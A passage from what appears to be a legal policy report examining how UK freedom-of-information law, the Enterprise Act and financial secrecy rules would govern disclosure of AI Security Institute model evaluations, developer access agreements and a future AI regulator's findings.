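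The exemption for security bodies covers even harmless information. A paragraph that the NCSC contributed to an AISI report is exempt, for example, because the NCSC is part of GCHQ. AISI is not on the list of security bodies, so to withhold its own work on national security grounds it would need section 24, which is subject to the public interest test. A minister can certify that either exemption applies. The certificate is conclusive unless the tribunal quashes it, and the tribunal can quash a section 24 certificate only if the minister lacked reasonable grounds.

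Section 27 exempts confidential information obtained from another state without proof that disclosure would do damage, although the public interest test still applies. A state includes any organ of its government, so results that CAISI passed to AISI in confidence would qualify. The exemption could cover a good deal of material, because the agreement described in the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* also covers research insights. If the Cabinet Office holds a copy of the US government's unpublished framework, the exemption probably covers that too. OpenAI is not a state, so papers that it sent directly to AISI don't qualify on that ground. The other half of section 27 protects relations between governments, and would easily cover ministers' correspondence about the White House's September request.

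Much of section 31 is written for regulators. AISI has no power to investigate whether anyone has broken the law, so it would have to rely mainly on the part about preventing crime. That part fits a working method for defeating a model's safeguards. A future AI regulator could use section 31 to protect open investigations without a new ban on disclosure, but it would have to weigh the public interest each time.

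Section 36 depends on a minister's reasonable opinion that disclosure would cause inhibition or prejudice. For statistical information, which might well include a table of success rates, the department has to prove the inhibition or prejudice instead. Section 36 applies only where section 35 does not, and section 35 covers anything that relates to the making of government policy, with no need to show harm. Section 35 is still subject to the public interest test, and officials must consider the particular public interest in releasing facts that inform a decision, as AISI's test results often do.

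Section 41 applies the law of confidence from *Coco v Clark*. The exemption is absolute, but the public interest still counts because it is a defence to breach of confidence at common law. Under section 41 it is breaking the confidence that must be justified, whereas under a qualified exemption the department must justify secrecy. Section 43 protects developers less because all of it is qualified. A trade secret, such as the design of an unpublished filter, is exempt without proof of harm, but a strong enough public interest could still require its disclosure.

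No Act specifically forbids AISI to disclose what developers tell it, so section 44 currently gives AISI little basis for withholding that information. Other public bodies are subject to such a bar, for example under the Enterprise Act.

### How officials and the Commissioner have applied them

No published response or decision appears to deal with AISI's access agreements or its evaluations, though departments publish only some of their responses, so someone may have requested this information. The published requests about AISI concern a conference in San Francisco in November 2024. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) described the target audience but withheld the names of invited individuals as personal data. The requester then asked for the organisations' names instead. The department's page *FOI2024-00441* (2024) records the outcome of that second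 request as "Information disclosed". Asking about institutions rather than people is probably sensible for model tests as well.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2025), dated 5 June, is a closer guide. It answers a request for briefings and notes from the technology secretary's meetings with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the competition authority, and from a roundtable that Google attended. The department took 38 working days and disclosed part of the material. It withheld the rest, citing seven exemptions, including those for security bodies, national security, international relations, policy-making and commercial interests.

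The department's national security argument relied on what it called the "mosaic effect". It said hostile readers could combine the requested papers with public information to build a detailed picture of the companies' capabilities and vulnerabilities. The argument is sound for some model information. For example, one table might show how often each type of attack gets past a filter, and another might show which products use that filter. Neither would be much use alone, but an attacker with both could work out where to start. However, almost any fact could be useful in some combination. The department did not publicly identify which information could be combined, and it supported its case with a general rise in attacks on national infrastructure, so an outsider can't tell how good the argument was.

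The department also wrote that social media platforms share key commercial details with officials, trusting them not to publish the platforms' commercial positions, and that disclosure would probably make companies reluctant to negotiate. It made a similar argument about foreign governments. This concern is stronger for AISI than for most departments, because developers can stop sharing information with it. But the department was predicting how companies would behave, and it gave no example of a company that had withdrawn after a disclosure.

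The Commissioner accepted a similar argument in December 2025. That decision apparently concerned a September 2024 request about ministers' meetings with Amazon over an £8 billion investment. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) released agendas, notes of two meetings and some emails. One agenda listed frontier AI safety legislation as a topic to discuss if someone raised it. The department withheld other material under sections 36 and 43, arguing that new ministers needed a "safe space" for candid briefings and that companies would otherwise be less frank. The ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025), dated 5 December, found that the department was entitled to rely on both exemptions and required no further action. If this was the same request, the complainant waited more than fourteen months for the decision.

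A complaint can lead to the release of more information even when it fails. The Treasury received a similar request about Amazon's investment and, according to the ICO's *HM Treasury* (2026), released more information at internal review and again during the Commissioner's investigation. The Commissioner also rejects individual exemptions, even when most of a refusal stands. In July 2025, the ICO's *Department for Business & Trade (DBT)* (2025) upheld most of a refusal about a minister's meetings with Anduril, a defence technology company, but ordered the release of material that the department had redacted because it concerned a minister's private office.

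The closest parallel to an AISI evaluation is less encouraging for the journalist. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), decided in June 2026, the ICO allowed the Home Office to withhold its evaluation of pilot tests of AI tools for processing asylum applications as policy-making material and as information received in confidence. The Home Office was deciding how to use these tools itself, so the policy exemption was an obvious one to claim. AISI's tests of a commercial product are less closely tied to any one policy decision, although the Cabinet Office could argue that they inform the government's decision whether to legislate.

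### Adding exemptions together

In June 2025 the science department weighed the public interest separately for each qualified exemption it cited. Seven weeks later, in *Department for Business and Trade (Respondent) v The Information Commissioner (Appellant)* (2025), three of the five UK Supreme Court justices held that departments can add up the public interests behind all the qualified exemptions that apply. The case began in November 2017, when the journalist Brendan Montague asked for information about working groups on trade deals after Brexit. The trade department cited the exemptions for international relations and policy-making. The Upper Tribunal held that the department had to weigh each exemption separately, but the Court of Appeal disagreed.

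Suppose the public interest in disclosing a document is worth 10 points, the harm to international relations 6 and the harm to commercial interests 7. If officials weigh the exemptions separately, neither outweighs the public interest in disclosure, so they release the document. If they add the two harms together, the total of 13 outweighs the 10, so they withhold it. The ruling changes the result only where no exemption is strong enough alone.

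Lord Sales and Lord Burrows, with whom Lord Lloyd-Jones agreed, reasoned that the test is ultimately about the public interest, and that adding the factors together gives the most complete picture of it. Everyone accepted that all the reasons for disclosure count together, so in their view the reasons against should too. Lord Richards and Sir Declan Morgan dissented. They read the Act as a series of separate exemptions, noted that nobody had relied on the cumulative approach before this case, and warned that it could let officials make a broad judgement where they ought to weigh each exemption carefully.

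The majority's logic is hard to fault, but the dissenters' warning applies especially to model information. A single AISI report can engage sections 24, 27, 36 and 43, and the arguments under each may rest on the same fear, that American developers will stop sharing. If 4 of the 13 points above come from counting that fear twice, the true total is 9 and the document should be released, but officials who don't check for overlap will withhold it. 39 Essex Chambers' *Supreme Court Narrows the Route To FOI Disclosure* (2025), a barristers' note, concludes that the ruling makes it harder for citizens to obtain information. The ruling also applies to refusals to confirm or deny. Officials must still show that each exemption applies before counting it. Under section 43, for instance, they have to show prejudice before adding commercial harm to the total.

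### The access agreement

OpenAI would like section 41 to cover its agreement with AISI, because the exemption is absolute. The main obstacle is the Information Tribunal's decision in *Derry City Council v The Information Commissioner* (2006). In March 1999 Ryanair sent the council a fax, marked "private and confidential", setting out the terms on which it would fly between Derry and London. In January 2005 Brian Hutton of the *Belfast Telegraph* asked how much Ryanair paid to use Derry's airport. The council eventually released the fax without the financial terms, and the Tribunal ordered it to release those as well.

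Section 41 covers only information that an authority "obtained" from someone else. The tribunal reasoned that the parties to a contract agree its terms between them, so the council had not obtained the terms from Ryanair. The exemption therefore did not apply, however confidential both sides had meant the terms to be. Gill, in *IT confidential*, called this the most significant part of the decision and a blow to many in the private sector.

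OpenAI would struggle to argue that its agreement is different, because Ryanair wrote the fax itself and the two sides never drew up a formal contract. If those terms were not information obtained from Ryanair, a developer's standard form probably isn't information obtained from the developer either. However, the tribunal accepted that technical information in a contract or its schedules might still count as obtained from the other party, so section 41 could protect a description of OpenAI's filters attached to the agreement. A promise of secrecy in the agreement would not guarantee protection, because a department can't contract out of the Act.

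That leaves the qualified exemptions, mainly section 43. The Cabinet Office could probably withhold any price and any term that revealed OpenAI's release plans. It would find it harder to withhold the clause on who reviews AISI's reports before publication, since that clause reveals a lot about AISI's independence and would be of little use to a competitor. Timing also matters. The tribunal judged the Ryanair terms as they stood in February 2005, when they were nearly six years old. A request that fails in January 2027 might succeed in 2030, when GPT-6 Astra will presumably be obsolete. For now, the Cabinet Office would probably release a redacted agreement with the confidentiality and review clauses visible, possibly only after an appeal.

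### The full evaluation report

The Act gives a right to information rather than to documents, so officials have to go through the report and withhold only what is exempt. They can refer the journalist to whatever AISI has already published, which is exempt under section 21 because it is available elsewhere.

The parts that OpenAI supplied are the easiest to withhold. The safeguard details it gives the AI Security Institute would fit section 41 and perhaps the trade secret limb of section 43. Section 23 would cover anything from the NCSC, and section 27 would cover anything that CAISI gave in confidence. The Cabinet Office would cite national security and the prevention of crime to withhold the steps the model took to break into the simulated network, and it would probably win because a reader could copy those steps.

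Whether AISI's own results can be withheld is more open to dispute. AISI staff produced them, so by the reasoning in *Derry* AISI did not obtain them from OpenAI, although OpenAI could object that a given result would reveal something it had supplied in confidence. The Cabinet Office would rely on sections 22A, 36 and 43 and combine the public interests in withholding the results under each. The journalist could reply that AISI has already published the models' success rate and a median cost, so releasing the remaining scores would do OpenAI little further commercial harm. That argument is reasonable for figures of the same kind, but it would not help with results from a test whose existence AISI has never disclosed. The cumulative approach makes it easier to defend a refusal to release those results.

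The journalist could improve the chance of disclosure by narrowing the request. A request for the number of runs, the dates of testing and whether OpenAI commented on a draft engages fewer exemptions than a request for the whole report, and the answers would fill some of the gaps in AISI's published account.

### The energy figure

Section 39 of the Act leaves environmental information to the Environmental Information Regulations 2004. The Regulations define this to include information on energy that affects, or is likely to affect, elements of the environment such as air, water and land. Information about the electricity used in a large series of tests fits that definition fairly well, though the Cabinet Office could argue that a single test uses too little to affect the environment. The Court of Appeal read the definition broadly in a 2017 case about the smart meter programme, so the journalist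 has the stronger argument.

The Regulations favour disclosure more strongly than the Act. Officials must start from a presumption in favour of disclosure, and commercial confidentiality is always subject to the public interest. To rely on it they have to pass four tests, which the Commissioner took from a case about Bristol City Council and applied to the Wales Office in a dispute that later reached the First-tier Tribunal (2025):

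1. The information is commercial or industrial.
2. The law protects its confidentiality, for example through the duty of confidence.
3. That confidentiality protects a legitimate economic interest.
4. Disclosure would harm that interest.

OpenAI might pass them if the figure were detailed enough. A competitor who knew the energy used and the amount of text the model produced could estimate how much computing each answer takes. A single total for all the tests would reveal much less. Officials cannot use the commercial exception for information that relates to emissions, such as exhaust from a data centre's own generators. The Supreme Court's majority noted that the cumulative approach already applied under the Regulations, so officials could still combine commercial harm with, say, national security.

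The Regulations also override any enactment or rule of law that would prevent disclosure under them. A statutory bar on disclosure is enough to withhold information under section 44 of the Act, but under the Regulations officials must still find an exception and weigh the public interest, even if another statute makes disclosure a crime. So if Parliament banned a future AI regulator from disclosing anything developers tell it, figures on energy, cooling water and emissions could still be released, unless the new statute expressly displaced this rule.

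All this assumes that the Cabinet Office holds the figure. If AISI ran its tests over the internet on OpenAI's servers, it may know what it paid but not how much electricity the servers used. The journalist can obtain only recorded information that the Cabinet Office holds or that someone else holds on its behalf. OpenAI's own meter readings don't meet either condition unless the access agreement provides otherwise.

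## The Enterprise Act: how the competition authority guards and publishes business information

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviews mergers and enforces competition and consumer law. AISI can rarely rely on section 44 of the Freedom of Information Act, but the CMA is subject to a broad statutory bar on disclosure. Part 9 of the Enterprise Act 2002 makes it a crime for CMA staff to disclose most of what they learn about a business unless the Act permits it. The CMA still publishes long reports about named companies, including frontier AI developers and their investors.

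### What the CMA holds about AI developers

In May 2023 the CMA began reviewing the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. By April 2024 it had counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia. It also examined five deals as possible mergers: Microsoft's with OpenAI, Mistral and Inflection, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. It cleared the Inflection deal and found that the other four fell outside its merger powers.

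Inquiries like these depend on contracts, revenue figures and plans that companies do not publish. To decide whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI, for example, the CMA had to consider how far OpenAI relied on Microsoft for computing power. So it presumably holds details of who supplies computing power to some frontier developers, and on what terms. It has much less reason to hold an unreleased model or a method for defeating a safeguard.

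The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* lets the CMA set rules of conduct for the most powerful digital companies. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google under the Act for general search, including the AI-written answers that appear among the results. Section 109, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Information sharing* (2024), brings information from this regime under Part 9. If Google has to tell the CMA how it chooses the sources for those answers, CMA staff who leak its reply commit the same offence as staff who leak a merger file.

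### What the bar covers and how long it lasts

The bar applies to "specified information", which section 238 of the *Enterprise Act 2002* defines as information that comes to a public authority in connection with certain functions. These include the CMA's work on mergers, markets and cartels, and functions under any law listed in Schedule 14 to the Act. The bar therefore also applies to other public authorities, such as council trading standards departments.

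Information can be "specified" even if nobody had to supply it. Leonard Spencer asked the medicines regulator, the MHRA, about medical device incidents that people had reported voluntarily. The MHRA released some information but withheld details such as each incident's date and the device's manufacturer and model. In *Leonard Spencer v Information Commissioner* (2018), the Upper Tribunal judge held that the bar covered voluntary reports too, since people sent them only because of the regulator's functions. If Parliament used the same wording for an AI incident register, the bar would cover a hospital's voluntary report about a chatbot, including the chatbot's name.

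The authority's own analysis is less clearly protected. Crystal Windows and Doors, a member of a consumer protection scheme for renewable energy, wanted to know why the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), the CMA's predecessor, had approved changes to the scheme's code. In *Crystal Windows and Doors Limited v Information Commissioner* (2013), a First-tier Tribunal case, both sides accepted that the bar protects only information that "comes to" the authority. Such information stays protected when officials repeat it in their own documents. But the tribunal ordered the OFT to release some internal emails and most of an internal paper, to which the bar did not apply.

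An AI regulator subject to the same wording would face a dispute over its own test results, similar to the one over whether AISI "obtained" its results from OpenAI for the purposes of section 41. A drafter could avoid the dispute by mentioning test results expressly.

Part 9 does not currently cover AISI's testing, because AISI has no functions under any of the listed laws. But ministers can add laws to Schedule 14 by an order that stands unless either House of Parliament annuls it. They can also specify secondary legislation directly, and the TSO's *The Enterprise Act 2002 (Part 9 Restrictions on Disclosure of Information) (Specification)* (2026), published in June, is a two-page order. If Parliament created an AI regulator, ministers could probably apply the whole of Part 9 to it with a similarly short order. That would be convenient, but MPs would spend much less time on the order than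 on a clause in a bill.

Under section 237, the bar covers specified information only if it relates to an individual's affairs or to the business of an "undertaking", roughly any organisation that trades. A general trend across many companies' models might therefore fall outside it. The bar lasts for the individual's lifetime, or for as long as the undertaking exists, so a figure that Microsoft gave the CMA in 2024 could still be covered in 2074.

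The MHRA had overlooked this limit in Spencer's case. It later objected that companies change their names and sell the rights to their devices, which makes it hard to tell whether an undertaking still exists. The Upper Tribunal accepted that this was difficult but held that an authority relying on the bar must show that it applies. AI companies also buy each other, and whole teams move between them, so a regulator could easily have the same trouble telling whether the developer of an old model still exists.

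Section 245 makes it an offence to disclose information without permission under Part 9, or to use it for a purpose Part 9 does not allow. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The offence also applies to people who receive information from the CMA and misuse it or pass it on.

### The gateways

The information gateways in Part 9 name a purpose, a recipient or both:

| Section | Recipient | Purpose | Main limit |
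|---|---|---|---|
| 239 | Anyone | Any | The CMA needs consent, which may have to come from both the supplier of the information and the business it concerns |
| 241(1) | Anyone, including the public | Helping the CMA carry out its own statutory functions | A recipient of unpublished information needs the CMA's agreement to pass it on |
| 241(3) | Another UK public authority | Helping it carry out functions under the Enterprise Act or laws listed in Schedule 15 | The recipient can normally use the information only for that purpose |
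| 241A | Anyone | Certain civil proceedings, or legal advice about them | It excludes information from merger, market and Competition Act cases |
| 242 | Anyone | Investigating or prosecuting crime in the UK | Disclosure must be proportionate |
| 243A | An overseas authority | Helping both the CMA and the overseas authority | It excludes information from market investigations |
| 243B | An overseas authority | Helping only the overseas authority | The same exclusion applies, and the CMA must consider how serious the matter is |
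| 243C | An overseas authority | A purpose that a cooperation arrangement permits | A minister must have designated the arrangement |

Section 240 once permitted disclosures that European law required, but the CMA's guidance of 23 July 2026, *Transparency and disclosure*, no longer lists it as a gateway. In its investigations, the CMA relies mostly on consent, often given by signed waiver, and on section 241(1).

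Suppose the CMA is examining a merger between two AI developers and asks AISI whether customers could easily replace one company's model with the other's. The CMA could send AISI confidential usage figures under section 241(1), because the advice would help the CMA with its own work. If AISI's staff noticed signs of a cyberattack in the figures, they would need the CMA's agreement before telling the NCSC. The CMA could contact the police itself under section 242. But it could not use section 241(3) to send AISI the figures for use in AISI's own research, because AISI has no functions under the Enterprise Act or the laws in Schedule 15.

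The three overseas gateways replaced the old section 243 on 1 January 2025. According to the explanatory notes to the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, the foreign authority's purpose must be connected with criminal investigations, or with civil enforcement of laws like those British competition and consumer authorities enforce. The US Federal Trade Commission would probably qualify because it enforces both competition and consumer law. CAISI probably would not, because it tests models and does not prosecute anyone or enforce consumer law.

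Before using section 243A or 243B, the CMA must consider whether the other country adequately protects confidential information and protects people against self-incrimination. For section 243B it must also consider whether that country would give the UK similar help. The foreign authority generally needs the CMA's consent to use the information for another purpose or pass it on. This gives only moderate reassurance to a developer worried about what the US government might do with its information, because the authority may do either without consent if its own law requires it. In that case the CMA expects the authority to tell it as soon as possible, so that they can discuss how to limit the harm.

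The 2024 Act also lets the CMA use its compulsory powers to gather information for a foreign regulator. A minister normally has to authorise this unless an agreement between the two governments provides for it. A foreign competition authority could therefore ask the CMA to demand papers from Google DeepMind in London, and Part 9 would cover whatever the CMA collected.

### Publishing a finding without the figures

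A gateway permits disclosure but does not determine how much to disclose. Section 244 of the *Enterprise Act 2002* requires an authority to consider three things first:

1. The need to leave out, so far as practicable, "sensitive information", which the authority thinks it would be against the public interest to disclose.
2. The need to leave out, so far as practicable, private information that might significantly harm an individual, and commercial information that might significantly harm a business's legitimate interests.
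3. How far it is necessary to disclose that private or commercial information for the purpose in question.

These are things the authority must "have regard to", so it may still publish a damaging figure if it has a good enough reason.

Suppose the CMA finds that a merger would leave one company supplying most of the AI models that British banks use. Publishing this finding helps the CMA do its job, so section 241(1) permits it. A rival could use the company's exact revenue from each bank to undercut it, and readers can follow the argument without those figures, so the CMA removes them. But the finding might depend on evidence that the merging companies were the last two bidders for eight of ten recent contracts. The CMA could publish that evidence even if it hurt the companies, because without it nobody could check the reasoning.

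An AI regulator could similarly report that a named model's safeguards failed to stop testers from using it to plan a cyberattack, while withholding the wording that got past them. That wording would count mainly as "sensitive information", because publishing it would endanger the public. The developer might also object that the finding itself would drive away customers. But the law protects only legitimate business interests, and those are unlikely to include selling a model to customers, such as banks, who don't know about its fault.

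Under the CMA's guidance, a company claiming confidentiality may have to identify the information, explain what harm disclosure could cause, and say how likely and how large that harm would be. The CMA does not accept blanket claims, and it makes the final decision. A company that makes a substantial submission should normally also supply a version without the confidential parts. Companies therefore do much of the redaction, and although they know best what is secret, they also have a reason to remove too much.

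The CMA usually treats financial and similar business data as confidential for two years. After that, it considers harm from disclosure unlikely, but it decides each case on its facts. Two years would often be too long for an AI company's prices or test scores, and could be too short for a flaw in a model's safeguards that has not been fixed.

The CMA can also replace an exact figure with a range. In its published documents, a market share of 34.6% normally becomes "[30–40] per cent". The ranges span ten percentage points, except at the bottom, where the CMA uses 0–5% and 5–10%. Ranges can reveal more than the CMA intends. If a market has only three suppliers, with shares of 40–50%, 40–50% and 0–5%, each of the two leaders must have at least 45%, because the other two suppliers cannot have more than 55% between them. Readers can therefore narrow the range for both leaders to 45–50%.

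Ranges would suit some AI findings well. A bank comparing safeguards needs to know whether one fails about 5% or about 50% of the time, but it rarely needs to know whether the figure is 52% or 57%. However, the ranges would be too wide for rare and dangerous failures. If one filter let through 1 in 10,000 requests for help with a weapon and another let through 400 in 10,000, both would fall in the lowest range.

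When people need the exact figures, usually to challenge the CMA's analysis, the CMA can give them access through a confidentiality ring. This is a defined group, generally of the parties' outside lawyers and economists, who promise in writing to limit how they use the information. They can't show it to their clients without the CMA's consent. For greater protection, the CMA can use a disclosure room, normally on its own premises, with rules on what advisers may bring in and take out.

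A similar confidentiality ring could let independent researchers check an AI regulator's tests without the regulator publishing an attack. It would be harder to staff, because many people qualified to judge such tests have worked for a frontier developer or hope to. Unlike lawyers, machine learning researchers also have no licence to practise that they could lose for breaking their promises. An AI regulator might therefore prefer a disclosure room.

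Companies also worry about disclosure to outside experts. In response to the CMA's 2026 consultation on its guidance, the law firm Freshfields raised what it called the "blanket notice" problem with disclosure to third-party consultants. The final guidance confirms that the CMA may share information with consultants it engages on a case. An AI regulator would probably need consultants even more than the CMA does, and a developer would want to know whether those consultants also advise its competitors.

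A company that disputes what the CMA plans to publish about a merger or market can ask the Procedural Officer, an official outside the case team, to review the dispute. It can also go to court. In *Tereos SCA & Tereos UK & Ireland Limited v Competition & Markets Authority* (2024), Tereos asked the Competition Appeal Tribunal to quash the CMA's refusal to make further redactions, calling the refusal wrong in law and irrational. The CMA had refused because, it said, the redactions would make its merger investigation less effective. An AI regulator could expect similar cases, and a developer might sue partly to delay a report due shortly before the launch of a new model.

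The CMA's rules on advance notice are much clearer than any AISI has published. The parties normally see the content of an ordinary announcement in advance, but the CMA does not routinely discuss the wording of a press release with them. If the news could move share prices, they typically receive the text at least an hour before publication, generally at 7 am, before the markets open. That gives a company time to prepare a statement but hardly enough to negotiate. An AI regulator would also need a rule for price-sensitive announcements, since a finding that named a Google model could affect Alphabet's share price.

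### Protection from defamation claims

Sections 108 and 173 of the Enterprise Act give the CMA's decisions and reports on mergers and markets absolute privilege, so a company cannot successfully sue the CMA for defamation over them, even if a statement is false and made with malice. Section 112 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* covers defamation for the digital markets regime.

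A body that publishes named findings about AI models would want the same protection, because tests can give wrong results. Suppose a regulator reports that a model wrote working malware in 70% of attempts, and a bank cancels a large contract with the developer. The regulator then discovers that its scoring program counted broken code as working, and that the true figure was 20%. A trading company can sue for defamation if a statement has caused, or is likely to cause, it serious financial loss, which this developer could probably show. The regulator could no longer argue that the statement was true. It might still win by showing that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest, but only after months of legal work and an examination of its internal emails.

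Large AI developers could afford such a case far more easily than most regulators could. Without privilege, the more likely harm is that officials, knowing this, would feel pressure to remove names from reports or describe a failure too vaguely for any buyer to use the information.

The privilege against defamation claims also removes a remedy from a company that has done nothing wrong. The developer could still ask a court to review whether the regulator had acted lawfully, but judicial review seldom leads to compensation for lost sales. Requiring the regulator to show the developer its factual findings before publication would be fairer, and the developer might spot the broken scoring program. The privilege does not protect against a claim for breach of confidence, so the regulator would still need a gateway for whatever it published.

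### Part 9 and Freedom of Information requests

Section 237(6) of the Enterprise Act preserves any power or duty to disclose information that exists apart from Part 9. A requester could argue that the duty in the Freedom of Information Act is one of these, and that Part 9 therefore does not prevent disclosure.

Malcolm Dey made this argument after buying goods from an online company based in France. He was dissatisfied with its service, and in August 2005 he asked the Department of Trade and Industry how many complaints it had received about the company and how many of them it had sent to trading standards officers. The OFT later took over the request and refused it under section 44. The Scottish Information Commissioner had accepted a similar argument in a case about a Scottish council.

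In *Malcolm James Dey v Information Commissioner* (2007), the Information Tribunal rejected the argument that section 237(6) preserves the duty to disclose under the Freedom of Information Act. It gave two reasons. First, that duty does not apply to information under an absolute exemption, so there was no duty for section 237(6) to preserve. Second, section 44 of the Freedom of Information Act exempts information if another law prohibits its disclosure "otherwise than under this Act". Anyone applying section 44 therefore has to ignore the Freedom of Information Act, because its duty to disclose would otherwise defeat every prohibition and leave section 44 with no effect.

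Dey also pointed out that the council in Hammersmith had already told him how many complaints it had received. The tribunal replied that the OFT held national figures, which were not the same information. He could not rely on section 241(1) either, because a gateway permits an authority to disclose information but does not require it to.

Shepherd and Wedderburn (2007) reported that the Commissioner in Scotland had said in several cases that Part 9 was not an absolute prohibition. Scottish authorities have their own Freedom of Information Act, which the tribunal in London declined to interpret. A Scottish council might therefore have had to release the sort of complaint figures that the OFT could withhold. The CMA is subject to the UK Act, so *Dey* is the more relevant decision for AI developers' information.

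A later ruling made refusals harder to challenge. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had declined to use a gateway in a different Act to answer a request. The Information Tribunal held that it could decide whether this refusal was reasonable, and found that it was. According to a summary by Blackstone Chambers, the Upper Tribunal ruled that neither the Commissioner nor the tribunal had that power. If the same reasoning applies to Part 9, someone who thinks the CMA should have used a gateway has to seek judicial review. Judicial review is expensive, and the judge would decide whether the refusal was lawful, not whether disclosure would have been better.

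Section 44 does not allow the public interest in disclosure to be weighed, as the First-tier Tribunal's *Crystal Windows* decision shows. One of the disputed changes had removed the duty to investigate complaints quickly and fairly. The Information Commissioner called the arguments for disclosure "particularly strong" but still upheld the refusal.

The CMA can also cite harm to its regulatory work under section 31. It considers that section 32, an absolute exemption for documents held for an inquiry, covers its in-depth merger and market investigations. But the Environmental Information Regulations override statutory bars on disclosure. A journalist might therefore have more success asking the CMA how much electricity an AI developer's data centres used than asking about the developer's prices.

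### Is the bar too broad?

The bar on disclosure applies equally to a trade secret and to the number of complaints about an online shop. It also lasts as long as the company exists, even though the CMA's rule of thumb is that most business data stop being harmful to disclose after two years. A researcher who asked in 2040 for Anthropic's 2023 British turnover could still be refused, although the figure would probably be of no use to a competitor.

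Defenders of Part 9 can reply that section 241(1) lets the CMA publish old or harmless information whenever this helps its work, and that section 244 lets it take account of the information's age and sensitivity. The bar on disclosure stops applying to information once the CMA has lawfully published it. A simple prohibition is easier to follow than a list of protected categories, which matters when a mistake can lead to prosecution. Companies that have to hand over their contracts under threat of a fine also have a fair claim to strong protection in return.

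This reply is convincing for the CMA's own reports, which contain a good deal about named companies. It is much weaker for requests from the public, because the CMA decides whether to use a gateway and outsiders cannot easily challenge a refusal. That difficulty matters less in competition law, where the CMA's inquiries usually end in a published decision. But an AI regulator might receive hundreds of incident reports and publish something about only a few. Part 9 would keep the other reports confidential while the companies concerned existed, unless the regulator chose to release them.

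## Financial regulators: strict secrecy with published stress tests

Britain's financial regulators work under a statutory bar on disclosing confidential information that is at least as strict as the CMA's. Yet every other year the Bank of England publishes how badly several named banks would each fare in a severe recession. The Bank supervises banks and insurers through its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets.

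These regulators may also learn about frontier models. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat to financial stability because of growing frontier AI capabilities. A bank that relies on a frontier model might have to tell its supervisor about faults in the model that the developer has never made public.

### What counts as confidential

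Under section 348 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, information is confidential if it relates to the business or other affairs of any person and a "primary recipient" received it for the purposes of regulatory functions under the Act. The primary recipients include the FCA, the Bank, the Secretary of State, their present and former staff, and experts they instruct. The information is confidential even if it has no value, its disclosure would harm no one, and the firm volunteered it. The section sets no time limit on confidentiality.

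A regulator needs consent to disclose such information, both from whoever supplied it and, if different, from the person it relates to. Suppose a bank tells the PRA that an AI agent running on an OpenAI model has sent payments to the wrong accounts. The report relates to the bank and probably to OpenAI, so the PRA would need consent from both.

The bar also applies to anyone who obtains the information, directly or indirectly, from a primary recipient. A journalist with a leaked FCA file is therefore under the same prohibition as the official who leaked it, unlike a journalist with a leaked AISI report.

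Information stops being confidential once someone has lawfully made it public. An unlawful leak does not have this effect, so the FCA may be unable to discuss a leaked document even after it has been widely read. The section also excludes a summary or collection of information if nobody can use it to work out anything about a particular person. An average across hundreds of insurance brokers would normally qualify, but an average across two AI developers would not. If a regulator announced that the two developers' models failed a safety test 30% of the time on average, a developer that knew its own rate was 10% could calculate that its rival's was 50%. Few companies build frontier models, so this exclusion would help an AI regulator much less than it helps the FCA.

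### The gateways and the offence

The Act leaves most of the detail to the Treasury. Section 349 permits a disclosure if it helps someone carry out a public function and Treasury regulations allow it. The Treasury made the main set, the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Disclosure of Confidential Information) Regulations 2001*, before the Act came fully into force. The Treasury and other departments have amended them many times since.

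The broadest gateway is in the current version of Regulation 3, which lets a regulator disclose confidential information to anyone if this helps it carry out its own public functions. It may also pass information to one of the other financial regulators to help with that regulator's work. Other gateways allow disclosure for criminal investigations, for certain civil proceedings, and to listed bodies that need the information for listed purposes. A regulator can attach conditions to what it passes on, and most recipients then need its consent to use the information in any other way.

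Some of the tightest conditions apply to information from abroad. Under regulation 9, a British regulator generally needs express consent to pass certain information about financial markets to another listed body if a foreign regulator shared it under a cooperation agreement and marked it as not for disclosure. Central banks are among the exceptions. A similar rule would suit test results that CAISI gave an AI regulator in confidence, and would leave the regulator free to decide what to do with the results of its own tests.

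In January 2026 the EU's financial supervisory authorities examined sections 348 and 349 when assessing whether British secrecy rules were equivalent to the EU's (ESAs, 2026). A regulator with a reputation for leaking would presumably receive less information from foreign authorities.

Section 352 makes it a crime to disclose information in breach of section 348, punishable by up to two years in prison. Someone who receives information through a gateway and uses it in breach of the regulations commits a lesser offence, punishable by up to three months. The accused has a defence to either charge if they prove that they had no reason to suspect the information was confidential and that they took all reasonable precautions.

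### A general ban or a test of harm

Section 348 applies whether or not disclosure would do any harm. Suppose the PRA holds two documents about the same bank. One shows that the bank may run short of cash next week, and publishing it could start a run. The other gives the bank's spending on office furniture in 2009. Section 348 covers both, so the PRA needs either consent or a gateway to release even the second. Because the section prohibits disclosure, the absolute exemption in section 44 of the Freedom of Information Act also applies. If Parliament had instead told regulators to consider harm case by case, the PRA would withhold the first document and could release the second to anyone who asked.

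Like Part 9 of the Enterprise Act, the ban is easy to follow but keeps a lot of harmless information secret. It also reassures banks, before they hand over a document, that the PRA cannot release it merely because an official thinks it is harmless.

The 2001 regulations do require an assessment of harm for one particularly sensitive category of information, which covers plans for rescuing or winding up a failing bank and related information. Before disclosing any of it, the holder must assess the possible effects on economic policy, commercial interests and any relevant investigation or inspection. The ban also applies, so a holder who concludes that disclosure would be harmless still needs a gateway. An AI regulator could apply both protections to safeguard flaws that have not been fixed and use a simpler rule for everything else.

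### Stress tests that name the banks

The Bank of England's stress tests are the closest equivalent in British law to a regular programme of published evaluations of named AI models. A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a hypothetical economic crisis. The 2025 exercise covered seven banking groups, which together account for 75% of lending to the UK's real economy.

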